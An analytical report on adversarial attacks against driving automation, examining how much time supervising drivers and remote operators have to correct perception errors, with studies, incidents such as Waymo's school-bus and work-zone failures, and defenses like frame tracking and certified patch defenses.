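Suppose an attack makes a car miss a stationary vehicle in its lane while traveling at 50 miles per hour, or 22.4 meters per second. A car that slows at a steady rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. openpilot's safety checks limit its braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, so a car that had detected the vehicle would start braking about 71 meters away. Until that point, the attacked car moves exactly as it should, and the driver can't tell from its movement that anything is wrong.

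Suppose the driver notices 71 meters from the stationary vehicle that the car is not slowing, then takes 2.5 seconds to react, as Chen's group and many others assume. The car covers 56 meters in that time, leaving about 15. Stopping takes 36 meters even with hard braking, at 7 meters per second squared, so the car hits the vehicle at roughly 17 meters per second, or 38 miles per hour.

The longest reaction time that would still avoid the crash is

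$$t_{\max} = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{car}}} - \frac{1}{a_{\text{driver}}}\right)$$

where $a_{\text{car}}$ is the car's normal braking and $a_{\text{driver}}$ is the hardest braking the driver can manage. In this example, it is 1.6 seconds. A driver with a foot already over the brake might manage that, but one who first has to wonder whether the car is just braking late probably would not. The limit rises to 2.2 seconds at 70 miles per hour, because the car would normally start braking from farther away, and falls to about one second at 30.

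A driver who needs 2.5 seconds can still stop by deciding to brake about 92 meters away. But that is almost a second before the car would normally begin to slow, so the driver can't yet tell whether it has detected the vehicle. A driver who did this would have to override the car every time it approached stopped traffic, even though it would usually have stopped by itself, and would get little use from the automation.

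The example also assumes that the car always starts braking at the same point. If a car normally brakes late, the driver has less time to react and more trouble telling a missed object from normal driving. In simulations without any attack, Chen and colleagues found that openpilot often approached a slower vehicle at nearly full speed and then braked sharply. A driver used to this would have little reason for alarm at 71 meters.

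### Stop signs, lane lines and false braking

A hidden stop sign leaves the driver even less time. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes gently for the sign would start about 26 meters from the line. If the driver waits until that point to see that the car isn't braking, and then takes 2.5 seconds to react, the car is 8 meters past the line before the brakes come on. This may do no harm if the junction is empty. If another car is crossing, $t_{\text{harm}}$ depends on when the two paths meet, which the driver can't control.

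An error in lane detection can leave a driver less than a second to take over. The dirty road patch needed an average of 0.9 seconds to steer a car out of its lane. Halfway through that time, a car on a highway would have moved only about 9 centimeters sideways, which a driver could take for ordinary wandering, and less than half a second would remain. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel it turn sooner, and leaving the lane does not always cause a crash, but a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react would be far too slow to keep the car in its lane.

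The driver may also have to steer against the automation. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people supervise a simulated car that steered toward a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation let go once the driver turned firmly enough, then gradually took over again after the driver relaxed for more than a second. Participants complained that the car resisted their steering. Both designs were deliberately simple, so production cars may resist less.

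False braking gives the supervising driver an immediate clue, but the person who most needs time to react is in the car behind. Suppose a car traveling at 50 miles per hour brakes for a phantom obstacle at 3.5 meters per second squared, with another vehicle following one second behind. If the supervising driver cancels the braking after 2.5 seconds, the car has lost about 20 miles per hour, and half the gap is gone if the driver behind has not yet braked. At 7 meters per second squared, the vehicle behind would hit the car after about 2.5 seconds if its driver had not braked, as the supervising driver begins to respond.

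### How long real takeovers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, found an overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Urgent situations shortened the times, and mentally demanding tasks tended to lengthen them. The assumption of 2.5 seconds is therefore reasonable as an average, but most of the studies started timing when people received a warning.

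Such experiments can also give drivers more time than an attack might. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave 57 drivers three beeps and a text message seven seconds before a simulated collision. In the example of the hidden car, the driver gets no beep, and the collision is only 3.2 seconds away when the driver's own car fails to brake.

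*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what happens after drivers take over on real roads, using video and vehicle data from 364 drivers whose cars carried openpilot-based equipment. In about two thirds of the recordings, the carmaker's own system was driving and openpilot only logged the data. The study includes 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle, and excludes planned turns, lane changes and stops at signs or lights.

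In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by the closing speed. In 78.5 percent of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Pressing the brake pedal is therefore only the start of $t_{\text{act}}$, because the car keeps closing in until it has slowed enough.

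Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. The typical driver's hardest braking in these cases was 3.3 meters per second squared, and only 17 percent of drivers exceeded 5. The example assumes 7, which is more than most drivers used in a real emergency, though some may not have needed to brake harder.

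In 97 of the 323 cases, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. These cases resemble a hiding attack, but there is no sign that anyone caused them deliberately. The recordings can't show whether the car's own system missed the vehicle or only the logging equipment did. They also can't show how often drivers fail to step in, because they include only takeovers.

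### A simulated driver against simulated attacks

Chen and colleagues did the most direct test of whether drivers could stop these attacks in time. They ran openpilot in a driving simulator, with the car traveling at 50 miles per hour toward a slower vehicle. The six scenarios included a lead vehicle that braked to a stop and another car that cut in.

The researchers used fault injection, which means changing the software's internal values directly, rather than putting patches into the simulated scene. They took the size of the errors from earlier patch research. In the distance attack, they added 10 meters to the estimated gap once the lead vehicle was within 80 meters, and 38 meters once it was within 20. In the steering attack, they changed the curve of the planned path by 3 percent while the car crossed the patch. A third attack combined the two. They ran each attack 120 times. With no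 safeguards, every run ended in a collision or a lane departure.

openpilot was not faultless to begin with. It also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, 10 of them when the lead vehicle braked to a stop. Some of the accidents that drivers failed to prevent may therefore have had little to do with the attack.

The simulated driver follows fixed rules. It brakes 2.5 seconds after a trigger such as a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, or a gap shorter than about one vehicle length. It steers back 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning, or after the car comes within half a meter of a lane line. The researchers also simulated automatic emergency braking (AEB), once with its own sensor and once with the same false data that misled openpilot. The table gives the share of accidents each safeguard prevented. The last column adds openpilot's limits on how hard the car may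 accelerate and brake.

| Attack | Driver alone | AEB alone, false data | AEB alone, own sensor | Driver, limits and AEB with own sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Steering | 48% | 40% | 41% | 53% |
| Both | 69% | 26% | 42% | 52% |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) with its own sensor prevented every accident in the distance attack, because it measured the true gap and did not need 2.5 seconds to react. When it relied on the false data, it prevented only 19 percent. AEB doesn't steer, so its effect on the steering attack was partly luck. In some runs the car was speeding toward the vehicle ahead, and AEB stopped it before it could leave the lane.

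In the combined attack, the driver alone did better than the driver with AEB and the limits. Chen and colleagues explain that AEB had the highest priority in their simulation, so it overrode the driver's inputs, including steering that might have kept the car in its lane. In a real car whose AEB controls only the brakes, the driver could still steer.

The results don't isolate the effect of this conflict, however. With the driver and openpilot's limits but no AEB, prevention fell to 38 percent. Adding AEB raised it to 50 or 52 percent, depending on the sensor. The limits may therefore account for much of the drop from 69 percent. Runs with the driver and AEB but without the limits would have settled the question, but the researchers report none.

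They also repeated the driver-only runs with faster and slower reactions.

| Attack | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 53% | 55% | 55% | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| Steering | 78% | 56% | 58% | 48% | 53% | 40% |
| Both | 71% | 70% | 68% | 69% | 61% | 53% |

A fast reaction helped most against the steering attack, where the one-second driver prevented almost twice as many accidents as the 3.5-second driver. In the distance attack, even the one-second driver failed in nearly half the runs, probably because some of the driver's triggers come so late that $t_{\text{clue}}$ has already used up the available time. A car closing on another at 20 miles per hour covers a gap of one vehicle length in about half a second, which is too short for any realistic reaction.

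The dip at 2.5 seconds in the distance row may be a reporting error. The published collisions and lane departures for that setting add up to 52 percent of runs, which would mean the driver prevented 48 percent of accidents, not the 40 percent reported. With that correction, the row would fall steadily from 2 seconds onward.

Slippery roads lengthen the last part of the response. When the driver, the limits and AEB working from false data were all active, halving the road's grip made little difference. Cutting it by three quarters, roughly as on ice, reduced the prevention rate for the steering attack from 47 percent to 18 percent.

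The simulated driver never looks away, never doubts a warning and always reacts after the same delay. Real drivers can be distracted, as the Ford crashes showed, so in this respect the results are too optimistic. But the simulation also leaves out that real drivers can see a slower vehicle far ahead and become uneasy long before the gap shrinks to one car length. The 40 to 69 percent range is therefore better evidence of how the safeguards compare than of how many real drivers would succeed.

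How many collisions are prevented depends heavily on the scenario. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react, but their car was traveling at 60 miles per hour and the attack began only once the gap was small. Openpilot's limits and the driver together prevented 17 percent of collisions, compared with 45 percent in Chen's distance attack. Adding AEB with its own camera raised this to 51 percent, compared with the 100 percent that Chen's group found. Zhou and colleagues explain that their attack changed the car's speed gradually, which delayed AEB until it was too late to stop.

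### A warning less than 2.5 seconds before impact

Zhou and colleagues also measured the warning time on a real car, in the test in which their Lexus hit a mock car. The attack was in software, but the test still shows how long a driver would have had to take over. The Lexus approached from 50 meters away with its cruise control set to 28 miles per hour, and its emergency braking system gave a warning 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision.

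A driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react would not have braked before the impact. A faster driver could have avoided the collision, but braking would have used part of the 1.5 to 2.2 seconds of warning. The mock car was moving at about 5 miles per hour, so the Lexus was closing on it at about 10 meters per second. At that closing speed, hard braking takes up about 0.7 seconds of the warning time, which leaves the driver 0.8 to 1.5 seconds to react.

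An attentive driver could have acted before the warning, because the mock car was in view throughout the approach and the Lexus kept advancing when it should have slowed. A driver who had learned to wait for the alarm would have lost most of the available time.

### People in driving simulators

In simulator tests of silent failures, many drivers do act, but often late. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a Level 2 car that sometimes failed, without warning, to respond to hazards such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The hazard, or something that hinted at it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. The drivers braked or steered in 186 of the 218 events analyzed (85 percent), but on average only about 1.1 seconds before the car would have hit the hazard.

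The researchers counted any such action as a success and paused the simulation at that moment, so they did not test whether the driver would have avoided a crash. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 meters in 1.1 seconds and needs 13 meters to stop under hard braking. If the cars were going that fast, the average driver would have stopped just in time and many others would not have. Drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about a second later when something such as a parked car initially blocked their view of the hazard.

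The participants had also practiced with a silent failure, and most had a windshield display showing what the car had detected, what it planned to do, or both. Drivers without that preparation would probably do worse.

One simulator experiment included a stickered stop sign. Aliebrahimi (2022), in *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, put 20 people in a simulated Level 2 car traveling at 55 miles per hour. She told them they had to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but not that the study was about cyberattacks. Each person made four drives in random order, with a different attack near the end of each.

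| Attack | Noticed it, out of 20 | Stopped the car, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers on a stop sign | 15 | 10 |
| Bright light on the windshield | 19 | 13 |
| Traffic lights that changed every two seconds | 19 | 14 |
| Instrument panel that kept going blank | 19 | 0 |

Only the stop sign and the bright light were attacks on the car's perception. In the other two drives, the traffic lights really were changing and the panel was blank, so there was no perception error to correct.

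Of the 15 people who noticed the stickers, only 7 stopped. Another 3 stopped without noticing the stickers, and Aliebrahimi suggests they saw that the car was not going to stop. A real driver would be most likely to act on that clue. The count of 15 may be too high, because it comes from a multiple-choice question asked after the drive, and one option was a physical change to the stop sign. The thesis also does not report where the cars stopped, so some may already have passed the line.

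Drivers had plenty of time to respond to the bright light, which flashed for about 30 seconds before the car would hit a pedestrian. It was also an obvious clue, because it blocked their own view as well as the car's sensors. Even so, 7 of the 19 people who noticed it did not stop. Aliebrahimi thinks they trusted the car too much. They apparently did not conclude that a car with blinded sensors was unsafe.

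Ban and Jeon's Level 4 experiment at Virginia Tech, *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, is less relevant than its title suggests. In it, 45 people sat in a simulated car that drove itself while some of them typed on a laptop. All six "attacks" were messages on the car's central screen, such as a false speed alert or a wrong destination, each with a two-second beep. None changed what the car perceived or how it drove.

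Participants responded by pressing a pedal, which took an average of 3.79 seconds for those with no other task, 4.57 for those who were typing, and 4.62 for those who were typing and playing a word game aloud. These times include reading a message of about 25 words, and some of the messages were not urgent, so people might respond faster to a simple alarm. Still, even the shortest average is longer than the 3.2 seconds that remain when the car in the earlier example fails to brake, so a clear alert at that moment might come too late for someone who had not been watching.

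### Would engineers call these errors controllable?

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has four classes of controllability, from C0 to C3, for rating whether people can prevent harm when a system fails. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that the classes describe how far the people in danger could still avoid injury by reacting in time. These people are usually average drivers, but a pedestrian who could jump out of the way also counts.

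Under the standard's rough guidance, a fault is C1 if at least 99 percent of people could usually avoid harm, C2 if at least 90 percent could, and C3 if fewer than 90 percent could. C0 covers faults that are generally controllable, such as an unexpectedly loud radio. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on electric motors built into wheels, explains that engineers combine a fault's class with the severity of the possible injuries and the likelihood of being in a situation where the fault matters. The result determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

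None of the success rates in these experiments reaches 90 percent. The simulated driver prevented 40 to 69 percent of accidents, half of Aliebrahimi's participants stopped for the stickered sign, and 85 percent of responses to silent failures came before the simulated collision. Taken at face value, these rates would put all the faults in C3, the class for faults that are difficult or impossible to control.

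The comparison is rough because the experiments did not measure what the classes describe. Chen's percentages come from runs with one artificial driver in different traffic scenarios, so they are not the share of drivers who would succeed. Missing a stop sign often harms no one, so the share of people who could avoid harm is probably higher than the share who stopped. But the 85 percent includes people who acted too late to avoid a crash. With 20 participants, the true share who would stop for the sign could be from about 27 to 73 percent. The classes also apply to malfunctions, whereas an attacked camera may be working as its makers intended.

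Still, a carmaker that wanted to rely on the driver would need much stronger evidence than any of these studies provides. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of drivers could avoid harm, it would have to test 29 randomly chosen drivers and see all of them succeed. The attack would also have to be unexpected, so the carmaker could test each driver only once.

According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the standard always assigns C3 when there is no human driver, although automated vehicles are prompting engineers to reconsider the definition. A driverless car's rating therefore does not depend on reaction times.

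## What remote operators can see and correct

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over in two or three seconds, but it can send a request for help to a remote operator in an office. The operator usually steps in only after receiving a request, and views the scene through the car's cameras. Because operators are trained and have a specific question to answer, boredom is less of a problem for them than for a driver on a long highway.

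### From request to answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven replied, though they kept many details confidential. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists respond to requests from a truck and cannot steer or brake it. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility described similar arrangements, but Tesla gives its staff more control.

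Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car sends a question about the cones to a shared pool of agents, and the system assigns the question to someone certified for that kind of request. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind both. The agent can answer the question, mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

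The car's software stays in control throughout. It often resolves the question before an agent replies, and it can reject the reply. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, the average time between request and reply is "a matter of seconds". Motional's and May Mobility's cars can also propose a plan, which the agent approves or replaces with another suggestion.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even though they lack full control of the car. Under SAE International's definitions, giving advice is not driving. But if a car waits at a junction for a person's answer and sets off because of it, that person has made the most important decision at that moment.

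Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, some of them 8,500 miles away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. No agent watches a car continuously.

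### How delay limits remote driving

In remote driving, the person steers and brakes through a video link, so any delay directly affects control. If the video takes $\tau_v$ seconds to arrive and the command takes $\tau_c$ seconds to travel back, a car moving at speed $v$ covers

$$x = v(\tau_v + \tau_c)$$

before it responds, even if the operator reacts instantly. With a total delay of 300 milliseconds, that is 4 meters at 30 miles per hour and 1.3 meters at 10. A late steering correction can also cause a new error, because the operator is correcting a position that the car has already left.

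*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The companies' figures vary considerably.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can staff move the car directly? |
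|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Only at 2 mph, to clear a traffic lane |
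| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Tesla told the senator that its staff take direct control only as a last resort, and only once the car has stopped or almost stopped. Waymo's tool lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, no one had used it outside training. Because both controls are for cars that have stopped or almost stopped, they can't keep a car traveling at 50 miles per hour from hitting an obstacle.

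A lost connection matters less for remote assistance than for remote driving, because the software is still driving. Several companies say their cars will pull over or stop safely if the link fails. But a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian would choose where to stop using the same faulty perception.

### Errors that trigger no request

In the earlier example of a hidden vehicle at 50 miles per hour, a driver had 1.6 seconds to react after the car failed to brake. Even if the car had sent a request at that moment, an answer that took "a matter of seconds" would probably have arrived too late. Waymo says it does not design these requests to help avoid collisions.

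A successful hiding attack may also give the car no reason to request help. Waymo's cars sometimes request help even when the software could confidently proceed, because a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful. These requests could catch some confident errors, but the software still has to recognize the ambiguity, and it would find none in a road that appears empty.

Failures in construction zones are a rough parallel, though they involve no attacker. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway work zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, attributes the problem to cars failing to recognize the zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other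 hazards, or both. It does not say whether any of the cars requested help. If the software had not recognized a zone, it would have had no basis for requesting help with it.

Waymo updated the software and gave remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a work zone, but the problem returned in the fall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Remote help after a car enters a work zone can shorten the danger, but workers may already be in the car's path.

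Remote staff can also help after a crash, when they have time to act. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the curb.

### When an attack stops the car

Remote staff have a better chance of catching an appearing attack. If a car stops for a false wall and requests help, the agent can study the video, rewind it and compare it with the 3D picture while the car stays still. A second person can look too. Traffic behind could still hit the stopped car, but the agent doesn't have to decide within 1.6 seconds.

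Even an agent who recognizes the error may not be able to get the car moving. Motional told the senator that its software will not carry out a plan if it detects an object in the path, whatever the agent suggests. This is a sensible safeguard against bad advice, but if the object isn't real, it also keeps the car stopped when the agent correctly sees an open road. Motional can then send someone to the scene, but that might take much longer than the attack.

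The same safeguard gives little protection against a hiding attack. If an agent approves a path through a pedestrian whom the attack has hidden from the car, the software checks the path against a list of objects that doesn't include the pedestrian, so the path can pass the check.

People can also stop driverless cars without sophisticated deception. In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco, and the cars stayed put until someone removed the cones. A remote worker could identify the problem at a glance but could not remove the cone. Unlike a laser attack, this method also left a physical object that a passerby could find.

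If enough cars stop at once, remote staff cannot answer them all promptly. This happened on December 20, 2025, without an attack, when a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they should proceed. From about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

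The number of agents needed is roughly

$$n = \lambda s$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per second and $s$ is the time an agent spends on each one. Waymo has not published its average handling time, but if it were 20 seconds, 70 agents could handle at most 210 requests a minute. That would allow each of 3,000 cars one request every 14 minutes. If 400 cars each reached a dark junction once a minute and needed an answer every time, Waymo would need about 133 agents.

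Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some were due to ordinary congestion rather than dark traffic lights. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops. First responders are known to have moved two cars by hand.

Waymo has since added alerts for surges in requests and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so they ask for help less often. This reduces the agents' load, but it also means a person checks fewer junctions. An attacker who stopped many cars at once might cause a similar backlog and delay help for cars elsewhere, though no one appears to have demonstrated this.

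### What an agent could detect

Whether an agent can recognize an attack depends partly on which sensor it affects. A laser attack on LiDAR leaves ordinary video intact. If the attack creates a false wall, the 3D picture may show an obstacle where the video shows open road, and the agent can see the contradiction. If it hides a pedestrian, the person appears in the video but may be missing from the 3D picture, which is harder to notice, especially if the agent is answering a question about something else.

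Attacks on a vehicle's cameras can also affect what the remote operator sees. Pulsed light may darken or wash out the video, and the operator can then tell that the picture is unreliable without knowing what it hides. Switching to another camera might help if the light reaches only one. If tape over a camera shifts a car's apparent position, the video could still look sharp and normal.

People can still correctly interpret the camera image in some attacks. A stop sign with stickers on it is still readable, and an agent asked about it could correct the software. A projected pedestrian might look flat or distorted, though this could be harder to see in a small video window than from the street. The rewind function, which a supervising driver doesn't have, is particularly useful against a stop sign that appears on a billboard for half a second, because the sign would be gone by the time the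 agent connected.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote operators can answer wrongly even when they have time and a clear question. On the morning of January 12, 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading students on the other side of the road. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out.

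The vehicle had stopped correctly, but the remote agent's wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally. No crash occurred. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so drivers at the scene either made the same error or ignored the law. The NTSB's preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered incorrectly.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither a missing license nor a slow connection seems a likely explanation, because the Waymo agents without US licenses work abroad and this one was in Michigan, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds. The stop arms were still out when the car moved, so an image a fraction of a second old should have shown them.

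The office's other question, why the car followed unsafe advice, is more important. Every company told Markey that its software would reject such advice. But a car requests help either because its software is uncertain or because the company wants a second opinion, and uncertain software has little basis for overruling the answer. Checking a path for obstacles also doesn't establish that driving along it is legal.

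A remote check caused the January violation, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces most of the earlier school bus violations to a software release from August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a bus set off again because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, reported no collisions, and finished updating the cars on November 17. A remote check might have prevented some of these earlier violations.

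### Suggested answers and missing experiments

The way a car presents its request could influence the agent's reply. A suggested answer tends to pull people's judgment toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An agent who sees a finished plan may look for reasons to approve it, particularly if almost every earlier plan was sound. During an attack, a path that runs through an undetected pedestrian can look reasonable on the 3D picture.

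In the Austin case, the prompt suggested a school bus with active signals and the agent rejected that suggestion, so the case is not evidence of anchoring. A narrow question can still limit an agent's attention to one object. Someone checking a bus's lights may not notice that a cyclist is missing from the 3D picture. Waymo also evaluates its agents partly on how long they take, which gives them a reason not to look around.

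Companies try to limit fatigue. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, Tesla's agents typically work 7.5 active hours per shift, and Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks. But none of the seven letters includes a rate of wrong answers or data on how accuracy changes over a shift. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't use staffing figures to estimate workload.

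No published experiment appears to have tested whether remote operators can recognize an attack on a car's perception. Studies of drivers supervising their own cars are a poor substitute, because a remote operator has a replay and a 3D picture but can't see the road directly. A useful test would give trained operators a normal stream of requests, a few of which contain false obstacles, missing pedestrians or damaged video. It could compare requests that ask an open question with requests that suggest an answer, and measure both accuracy and response time. The results would apply only to attacks that trigger a request.

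Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced plans for a bill that would set standards for remote workers' location, qualifications and connection delay, and require companies to report on their operations. In the Austin case, the agent's location and connection were probably not the problem. Reporting could be more useful if it included wrong answers from remote workers and dangerous errors where the car never requested help.

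## Automatic checks, warnings and driver training

Remote staff can help only when a car sends them a request, and a supervising driver often notices an error only when the car starts to drive incorrectly. Software that detected an attack could correct the error or at least alert someone. Researchers have built many such checks but have tested few against an attacker who knew how the check worked.

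### Comparing each frame with the last

The simplest defense is to alter the camera image slightly before it reaches the detector, in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern but preserving the view of the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested this on strips of sunlight that had already fooled three lane detectors. Blurring the image or adding noise removed almost none of the false lines, and reducing the number of color shades removed 18 percent of them at best. The heaviest JPEG compression removed 39 to 45 percent but visibly degraded the picture, and compression mild enough for normal driving usually removed less than 25 percent. Such filters are better suited to patterns that depend on fine detail. A strip of sunlight is a large bright bar, so it survives a lot of blurring.

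Comparing frames over time worked better. A method called Kalman filtering stopped the software from accepting 58.5 to 68 percent of the false lines, depending on the detector. The filter predicts where a lane line should appear in the next frame, then moves its estimate only part of the way toward the new measurement:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} + K\,(z - \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured position, $\hat{x}$ is the new estimate, and $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the filter gives the measurement. Suppose the real line is 1.8 meters to the left of the car, the detector reports a strip of sunlight at 0.8 meters, and $K$ is 0.2. The estimate moves 20 centimeters in the first frame. If the detector keeps reporting the strip, the estimate moves almost 90 percent of the way to it within ten frames, or half a second. Software can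 also reject measurements that are too far from the prediction, though a strip that diverged gradually from the real line might still pass. The researchers did not redesign their strips to get past the filter, so its success rate could be lower against someone who did.

Tracking can also reveal a hiding attack, because real stop signs don't vanish as a car approaches them. When a tracked object disappears for three frames in a row, the software in *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to create up to ten slightly altered copies of the original detector. Each copy receives a differently scrambled version of the image. A patch computed against one fixed network is less likely to fool all of these copies.

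The researchers attached a printed patch to a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. Between 8 and 4 meters from the sign, the patch fooled the ordinary detector in every frame. With the defense, the patch succeeded in about 6 percent of frames over the whole approach. The defense did less well on footage that an outside group recorded from a vehicle traveling at 20 kilometers per hour. In that footage, two patches fooled the ordinary detector in 72 and 76 percent of frames, and the defense reduced both figures to about 34 percent. Running ten generated detectors on every frame, without waiting for a trigger, lowered the rates to 22 and 31 percent, but it also cut the processing speed of a small onboard computer from about 67 frames per second to 5.

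The version with a trigger fails if a patch works from the moment the sign comes into view. The software never tracks the sign, so it can't detect the sign disappearing, and the extra detectors never start. Wu and colleagues also note that their defense doesn't address phantoms.

### Checking whether an object makes sense

To stop an appearing attack, software has to reject something the detector has found. GhostBusters, a phantom detector built by Nassi and colleagues, examines each detected road sign with four small neural networks. The first receives only the sign's surroundings and checks whether a sign belongs there. The second checks for an unnatural surface, such as bricks or leaves showing through the picture. The third measures brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects. The fourth estimates depth from movement between frames. A final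 network combines the results.

On a test set of 5,108 images, the combined detector caught 99.4 percent of phantom signs, and a single network trained to do the whole job caught 97.6 percent. The researchers chose a threshold that produced no false alarms (real signs rejected as phantoms). If half the images showed real signs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one sign in 850. The images came from city streets at night and from signs projected onto nine surfaces, so the results don't apply to projected pedestrians or lane lines.

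The researchers also attacked GhostBusters with eight methods that use full knowledge of its networks. The four networks combined stayed far more accurate than any one of them alone. An attacker can choose what to project but has little control over the wall's texture or how the picture shifts as the car moves.

Software can also compare two interpretations of the same camera image. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one network draws boxes around objects and another marks the pixels that belong to each object. Researchers drove a test vehicle toward a printed stop sign with a pattern computed to fool the first network. That network missed the sign at 25 and 20 meters, but the second still found it, and the software flagged the mismatch. The road test didn't include a pattern designed to fool both networks, so it doesn't show whether the check would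 catch one.

Natural-looking patterns are harder to defend against. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* found that most of the defenses it tested against DiffSign's drawings gave only partial protection, even at high strength. Some of these defenses look for regions that resemble an artificial patch, and a drawing of a ghost or a panda may not resemble one. With one of them, 97 percent of real signs were still detected, but it also seemed to give the least protection.

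### A guarantee against small patches

A new attack could undo any of these results. Certified defenses avoid this problem by proving that no patch of a given size can change the model's answer. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser, an existing certified defense, to traffic signs.

The software classifies the image 36 times, each time with a square blacked out in a different position. The squares overlap so that at least one completely covers the attacker's patch, wherever it is. If the 36 answers disagree, the software adds a second blacked-out square and looks for an answer that stays the same wherever the second square goes.

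The proof assumes that all 666 ways of placing one or two squares on the clean image give the right label. If an attacker then adds a patch, the square that covers it removes its effect, so every combination that includes this square still gives the right label. The right answer therefore passes the test, while a wrong answer fails because it changes when the second square covers the patch.

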